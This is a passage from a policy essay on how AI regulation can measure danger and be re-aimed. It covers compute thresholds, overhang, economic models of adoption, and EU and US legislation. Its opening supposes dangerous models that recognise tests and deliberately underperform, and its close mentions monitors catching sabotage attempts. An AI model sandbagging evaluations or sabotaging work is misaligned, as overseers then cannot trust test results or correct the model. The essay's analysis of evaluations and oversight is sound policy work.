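Requiring two or three flags improves on a single measure in both columns, so the rule becomes both more accurate and more precise. Real measures would do less well because their mistakes overlap. If a tenth of dangerous models can recognise tests and deliberately underperform on all of them, no way of counting flags will catch more than about 90% of dangerous models. Loss is worth including mainly because it is likely to fail for different reasons than the other measures.

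The drawback is that nobody can tell in advance which models the rule will cover. A developer can calculate its training compute before training starts, but it would learn the model's capability index only after it had paid to train the whole model. Someone also has to decide how many limits a model must cross, and that choice can determine whether a model is covered. With a loss limit of 0.89 and an index limit of 145, a rule that applies when a model crosses either limit covers both GPT-4.5 and o3, while a rule that requires both covers neither. A company whose model crossed only one limit would argue that the other was the better guide, and given the present evidence, it might well be right.

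Lawmakers could regain some clarity by using the measures in order. A low loss would only require a developer to run the slower and more expensive tests, and those results would decide whether it could proceed. But o3 would not have triggered those tests, because further reinforcement learning on an existing model doesn't change its pretraining loss. The law would need a second trigger for large reinforcement learning runs, and the obvious way to identify one is to count its operations.

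## Can a rule be re-aimed when better information arrives?

Lawmakers could tolerate a poor measure of danger if they could replace it as soon as a better one appeared. Training compute went from a fairly good guide to a doubtful one in about two years, and its replacement may not last longer. The harm from an inaccurate rule therefore depends partly on how quickly someone can change it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

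David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why corrections tend to come late. While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) quotes him as saying that by the time the effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow". A city could have restricted cars easily in 1910, but nobody could have shown what they would do to the air. By 1960 there was plenty of evidence, but restricting cars was harder because many suburbs could be reached only by car.

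*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, says a technology is hard to control late because groups have grown up around it and want it to continue. It adds that besides knowledge, a government needs technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. It may lack any of these four when the evidence arrives.

Collingridge's main advice was to prefer technologies whose mistakes people can easily correct. He also recommended keeping alternatives open and preventing any one technology from becoming entrenched. As Genus and Stirling explain, a system of many small units leaves more options than one that depends on a few large, expensive installations. Frontier AI fits this advice poorly because a handful of companies spend billions on data centres and thousands of businesses build products on their models. However, a developer can change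 a model on its own servers overnight, although once it publishes the weights it can't change the copies that others have downloaded.

### Why rules harden too

Rules become entrenched much as technologies do, and legislation is slow to begin with. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and AB 1, which would cut its compute threshold to a tenth, followed in December 2026. If AB 1 passes in 2027 on the usual timetable, it will take effect in January 2028. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as assumed earlier, reaching a given capability will by then take about a twelfth of the computing it took in September 2025. The lower threshold would only roughly restore the coverage SB 53 had when Newsom signed it.

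Companies that have invested in complying with a rule also have a reason to resist changes to it. A developer that has built its record-keeping and hired auditors to suit one definition would have to pay again for another, and it may not mind that newcomers face the same expense. Anyone the current rule exempts has an even stronger reason to resist. A startup that trains models using between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations would notice a lower threshold immediately, whereas the public would hardly notice the small reduction in risk. This is a reason to expect lawmakers to loosen overly broad rules more readily than they tighten overly narrow ones.

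A proposed moratorium on state AI laws would have made change even harder. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Leicht doubted that anyone yet knew enough for comprehensive regulation, but he opposed the moratorium because AI might require action at any point.

### What builds up under a limit

A limit on AI progress is especially awkward to change because of *overhang*. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines this as how much leading laboratories could quickly improve their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to. Larsen and colleagues find an overhang in almost every proposal for slowing AI down. Its source depends on what the rule leaves unrestricted. Under a limit on pretraining loss, researchers keep inventing better training methods that their company isn't allowed to use fully. Under a cap on research computing, the company could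 move chips from serving customers back to research. Under a deployment lag, the company has new models that are better than the ones its researchers are allowed to work with.

Suppose a company normally gains one point of capability a month, and a government freezes its models for 12 months. Its researchers keep working and accumulate 0.6 points of unused progress a month, or 7.2 points in all. After the freeze, the normal rate resumes, and the company can apply all 7.2 saved points within a month. The government can lift the freeze all at once or cap capability gains at two points a month.

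| Policy | Capability at month 12 | At month 13 | At month 20 | Largest gain in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 12 | 13 | 20 | 1 |
| Freeze that ends at once | 0 | 8.2 | 15.2 | 8.2 |
| Freeze that ends gradually | 0 | 2 | 15.2 | 2 |

The freeze lasts a year but delays the company by less than five months in the long run. If the freeze is lifted all at once, the company makes eight months' normal progress in one month, which gives safety researchers hardly any time with the models in between. Lifting it gradually avoids this jump, and by month 20 the company is as far along as it would be after a sudden end.

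Overhang can make a rule hard to re-aim. Suppose a government limits research because it fears loss of control, then learns that misuse is the greater danger. It would like to drop the research limit and restrict the release of weights instead. But dropping the limit would release the capability gains that had built up under it. The government may have to keep a rule it no longer believes in, at least for a while, because ending it has become dangerous.

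Larsen and colleagues don't regard overhang as a decisive objection. They think it makes a limit harmful on balance only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra time was worth. They also point out that a government could lift the limit gradually or keep it. The essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* questions the objection's assumptions that the company would recover all the lost progress rather than part of it, and that researchers learn much more from strong models than from weak ones. The 60% recovery in the table is an assumption of the example. AI Impacts treats the extent of the recovery as an open question, and its companion article *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* says at the start that nobody knows whether growth after a pause would be extremely rapid.

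The blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues that a slowdown should be timed so that AI moves slowly through a critical window of capabilities, the range in which efforts to reduce risk achieve the most. If the dangerous range in the table ran from 3 to 8 points, freezing at 0 and then suddenly lifting the freeze would be the worst of the three policies, because the company would pass through the whole range in one month instead of five.

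The problem grows with the length of the slowdown. Lifland and colleagues expect domestic limits to be fairly short-lived, because rivals abroad would catch up within about a year. An international agreement might last for decades, and unused chips would pile up throughout. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines the AI Futures Project's plan for such an agreement and warns that a country or company that broke it could have superintelligence within a week by switching on all the banned techniques. Each party would be tempted to break the agreement first, and more parties would become able to as chips and know-how spread. Lifland and colleagues take this danger seriously enough to have proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", a drastic measure for ending a rule safely.

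### Learning by waiting

If governments find it hard to change course later, they have more reason to start cautiously. Economists have studied how much caution this justifies, and their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how society learns about a technology.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns over time whether a technology is harmful, however widely it is used. Suppose a new technology has a 20% chance of being harmful and, if it is, the harm has a 50% chance of becoming apparent each year. After one year without bad news, the chance that it is harmful falls to 11%, after two years to 6% and after three to 3%. Waiting is valuable because an industry that has reorganised around the technology may be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt the technology gradually,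 and typically faster as confidence grows.

Their most surprising result is that faster growth in a technology's productivity can justify slower adoption if the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to that productivity. Faster growth puts more of the benefits in the future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them, while being stuck with a harmful technology does more damage.

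Companies would adopt AI too fast if left alone, because they don't bear all the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Regulating every sector the same way would help but usually wouldn't be enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the two suggest combining a tax on machine learning with limits on its use in particular sectors.

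### Learning through use

Gans (2024) changes that one assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If people discover harms only by using a technology, waiting teaches them nothing, and faster adoption reveals the harms sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a trial with 1,000 people, but it will almost certainly appear among 100,000 customers. About ten of those customers will be affected, which is acceptable if the harm is a bad homework answer but not if it is an engineered pandemic.

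A small example shows how much the assumption matters. A technology has a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad. In full use, it brings a benefit of 10 a year if good and a loss of 20 a year if bad. A government chooses how widely people may use it in the first of two years. Nobody can reduce its use afterwards, but if society has learned that it is good, everyone adopts it in the second year. Use at a tenth of the full scale is enough to learn whether it is good or bad. If nobody has learned this, full use in the second year is still slightly better than none on average.

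| Use in the first year | Expected value if society learns by waiting | Expected value if it learns only through use |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 | 2 |
| A tenth | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| None | 7 | 1 |

Waiting is best in the first column and worst in the second. A small start is nearly as good as waiting in the first column and much better in the second, so it suits a government that doesn't know how it will learn. Full use becomes the best choice, with a value of 8, if people can abandon the technology after a bad first year. Gans likewise finds that the case for faster adoption is stronger if society can reverse it.

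AI seems to involve both kinds of learning. Researchers had to build models that could hack before they could discover how models behave in badly isolated hacking tests. But interpretability research can reveal more about an existing model without changing its capabilities. Gans's argument is therefore strongest for the everyday effects of products that a company can withdraw, and weakest for publishing the weights of a model that might help someone make a weapon.

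### When the developer knows more than the regulator

Both of these models assume that new information becomes public, but an AI company usually learns it first and has reasons to keep quiet. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for rules that still work when a regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything. They assume that research is irreversible and that the developer always wants to go further than society would.

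Under their best rule, the developer pays a fixed fee to take part, then no additional tax on each further step until it reaches a hard quota and must stop. Below the quota, the developer is free to respond to whatever it learns. If a developer that is more eager than society to continue decides to stop, it must have found something that would make society want to stop too.

The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call *weak optimism*. Suppose each stage of research is worth 10 to the developer and to society, and a disaster would cost society 1,000, of which the developer would bear 100. The developer will continue if the risk of disaster is below 10%, but society would want it to continue only if the risk is below 1%. If nothing goes wrong, the developer's estimate of the risk might fall from 9% to 5% to 2%. The developer has good reason to continue at every stage, even though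 the risk stays above society's 1% limit. Without a quota, a constant tax on research can allow unlimited losses in the worst case.

This type of rule resembles a *regulatory sandbox*, in which companies may test new products within set limits without meeting all the usual requirements. Regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had set up sandboxes for financial technology by 2020, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to create them for AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that if the regulator is learning too, it should adjust the quota as its view of the danger changes. The regulator's expertise then matters a great deal, because a regulator that learns nothing has no basis for adjusting the quota.

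### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting with learning through use. In its model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale down again. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble, either because it would receive an unusually large share of the gains or because other people would suffer much of the harm.

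The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, using only its own information, and forbids the company to go faster. It revises this cap as it learns more. Koh and Sanguanmoo call the rule an *adaptive speed limit* and prove that no other rule gives a better guarantee in the worst case. The argument has two steps:

1. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. No rule could then do better than the path the regulator would choose itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that path is worth.
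2. The speed limit does guarantee that much. If the company goes as fast as it may, it follows the regulator's path. If it goes slower, it has learned something worrying or wants to wait for news, and because it likes gambling more than society does, society gains at least as much from its caution.

The second result concerns rules that work only if the regulator sticks to a plan it will later want to abandon. For example, a regulator might offer permanent approval to companies that test early, but if a test then revealed a serious danger, it would want to withdraw the approval. Companies that foresaw this would not rely on the offer. If the technology can take only a limited number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only one of the rules with the best guarantee that the regulator never has reason to replace. This also holds if the extra time lets people develop protections, provided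 those protections get no easier to develop as the technology scales up.

This is the best theoretical support for the adjustable pace that Leicht describes, in which development speeds up when people are comfortable with security and resilience and slows down when they aren't. But the model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the regulator can observe the level of the technology, which nobody can yet do reliably for AI, and can change the cap in every period without waiting for a legislature. It also assumes that there is only one company, so no foreign rival can overtake it. Most importantly for retargeting, it assumes that the technology is either good or bad and that the regulator only decides how fast it should grow. A government therefore can't use the model to decide when to stop limiting research and start limiting the release of weights.

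Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature in hindsight, because further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

### How quickly lawmakers have changed course

The European Union has the longest record of trying to keep an AI law up to date. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. According to Leicht, its drafters first focused on finished systems for particular uses, then added rules for general-purpose models at the last minute as those became dominant. Developers then began to gain more from letting models reason for longer and updating them often. The Act's training-compute threshold and pre-release duties fitted these methods badly, and a code of practice had to correct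 part of the mismatch.

Better forecasting might not have helped much. Leicht argues that outsiders could not have predicted reasoning models from how companies bought and used chips, because the same chips serve almost any method. Effects on jobs or economic growth are easier to see, but they may appear only after a sudden improvement has already happened.

The Act allows some changes without a new law. According to Michelle Lopes Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026), the Commission may amend the compute threshold to account for better algorithms and hardware. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object and can extend this to six. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in August 2026.

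The Commission could not postpone the duties for high-risk uses in this way, because the dates were in the Act itself. In November 2025 it proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of those duties would have begun. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. The amendment also extended the Act to a newly prominent harm by banning AI apps that create fake nude images of people.

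Eight months is quick for the EU. If efficiency triples each year, the computing needed for a given capability would roughly halve in that time, compared with falling by a factor of about 37 in the time it took to pass the original Act. But the change came so late that companies had to prepare for duties that might not apply. Companies that spent money early lost out to those that waited, and more companies may wait next time.

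American states have made smaller changes. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to recommend updates, which only the legislature can adopt. In March 2026, New York lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to match California's wording and, as the Center for Data Innovation notes, removed its coverage of distilled models. The amendment made compliance easier for companies operating in several states, but it reopened a gap that New York had closed nine months earlier, even though the evidence for the gap had not weakened.

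According to Maldonado, the first model above 10²⁶ operations was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, in February 2025, and forecasters expect about 30 notable ones by 2027. Maldonado wants Congress to tell the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, with a fixed process for updating it. The center would need a reliable test of those capabilities, but the existing tests have the weaknesses described in the last section.

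### Rules that expire

A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. Delay usually keeps a rule in place, but here it lets the rule expire, so supporters have to win a vote while opponents only have to prevent one. Companies know when the rule is due to end, but not what will replace it.

An expiry date does not guarantee a serious review, because renewal can become routine once an industry depends on a rule. Congress created its terrorism insurance programme as a temporary measure in 2002 and had renewed it four times by 2019.

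For AI, the usefulness of a sunset clause depends heavily on the kind of rule. A duty to report incidents can expire without causing a jump in capability. But the expiry of a cap on research would release any capability overhang at once. Because everyone would know the date in advance, companies could save up methods and reserve chips for it. A sunset clause for such a cap should therefore loosen it in stages.

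Dean and Larsen would treat a cap as temporary in another sense. They think a 15% cap might gain a year, which is too little time to prevent a disaster, so they want governments to use that year to set up something more durable. This is sensible if the replacement is ready in time. Otherwise, governments will have to choose between extending a rule designed for one year and releasing what has built up under it.

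### Letting officials move the threshold

Legislatures can keep the structure of a law and let officials change its numbers. This is much faster than passing a new law, and companies know what kind of change to expect. In Europe, the objection period lasts at most six months, though the computing needed for a given capability would fall by about 40% in that time.

Limits on officials' power to update a rule can keep them from correcting its mistakes. The July version of the FRONTIER Act let officials only raise its thresholds, so they could have exempted models that turned out to be harmless but could not have added small models that turned out to be dangerous. Officials who can change only a number also can't correct a bad choice of measure. If training compute no longer tracks the danger, moving the threshold fixes some mistakes but creates others.

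Lawmakers could make the changes more predictable by writing them into the statute. The threshold might start at 10²⁶ operations and fall by a factor of three each year, reaching about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. Companies could plan for this, and lawmakers wouldn't have to vote again to keep up with more efficient training. But the schedule would still fail if developers changed methods again, as they did with reasoning models, and it would cover more small firms each year as computing became cheaper.

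Regulators could also define the frontier by comparing models with each other instead of setting a numerical threshold. Maldonado notes that the EU already describes "high-impact capabilities" by reference to the most advanced models. Such a definition keeps up with progress automatically. But a developer can't be sure when it starts training whether its model will qualify, because that depends on what competitors release in the meantime.

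Leicht raises a political difficulty with laws that adjust themselves or take effect only once a condition is met. Politicians want to show voters that they have dealt with a problem, and a law that does nothing visible for years earns them little credit. This objection was stronger in 2025, when few voters cared about AI, than it is after an election in which candidates campaigned on the issue. But voters who are paying attention may instead demand immediate restrictions, which are the most likely to need changing.

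### A regulator with broad powers

The most flexible approach is to give an agency a general goal and let it choose the means. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article by Hashim and colleagues, compares three such federal proposals from late 2026, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

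The three proposals differ in what the regulator could do. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Like other checks before release, this would not prevent harm inside the laboratory. The draft SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Besides embedding evaluators, it would let the regulator require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It comes closest to an adaptive speed limit and would give officials the most freedom to respond to a new understanding of the risks, because they could move from testing models to slowing research without returning to Congress.

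Even with this regulator, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin. At the assumed rate, the computing needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about five before the regulator made its first decision. Courts could delay it further. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so Congress would have to state plainly that the regulator may change what the law covers.

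This approach is the least predictable for companies. A developer might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model before learning whether it is allowed to use it. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo of similar uncertainty in medicine, which found that implant patenting fell by 35% after courts seemed likely to extend product liability. Some of the lost inventions may have been dangerous, but the threat of liability discouraged safe and dangerous ones alike.

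Broad discretion is also easier to abuse. Lifland and colleagues point out that a compute cap applies equally to every frontier company, whereas officials could use a limit based on their own judgment of risk to punish a company they dislike, and the bias would be hard to prove. In June 2026, the government used executive power to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, then largely reversed the restrictions within three weeks. No legislature could have corrected a mistake so quickly, but the companies and foreign defenders that relied on the models had no warning.

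A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by announcing in advance which evidence would change its limits, and by how much. For instance, it might allow a gain of four points on a capability index every six months, and raise this to six points once monitoring software caught 95% of sabotage attempts in a standard test. Companies could then estimate the next limit, as long as they could see the evidence. They would also have a commercial reason both to improve the monitoring and to make the test easier than it should be.
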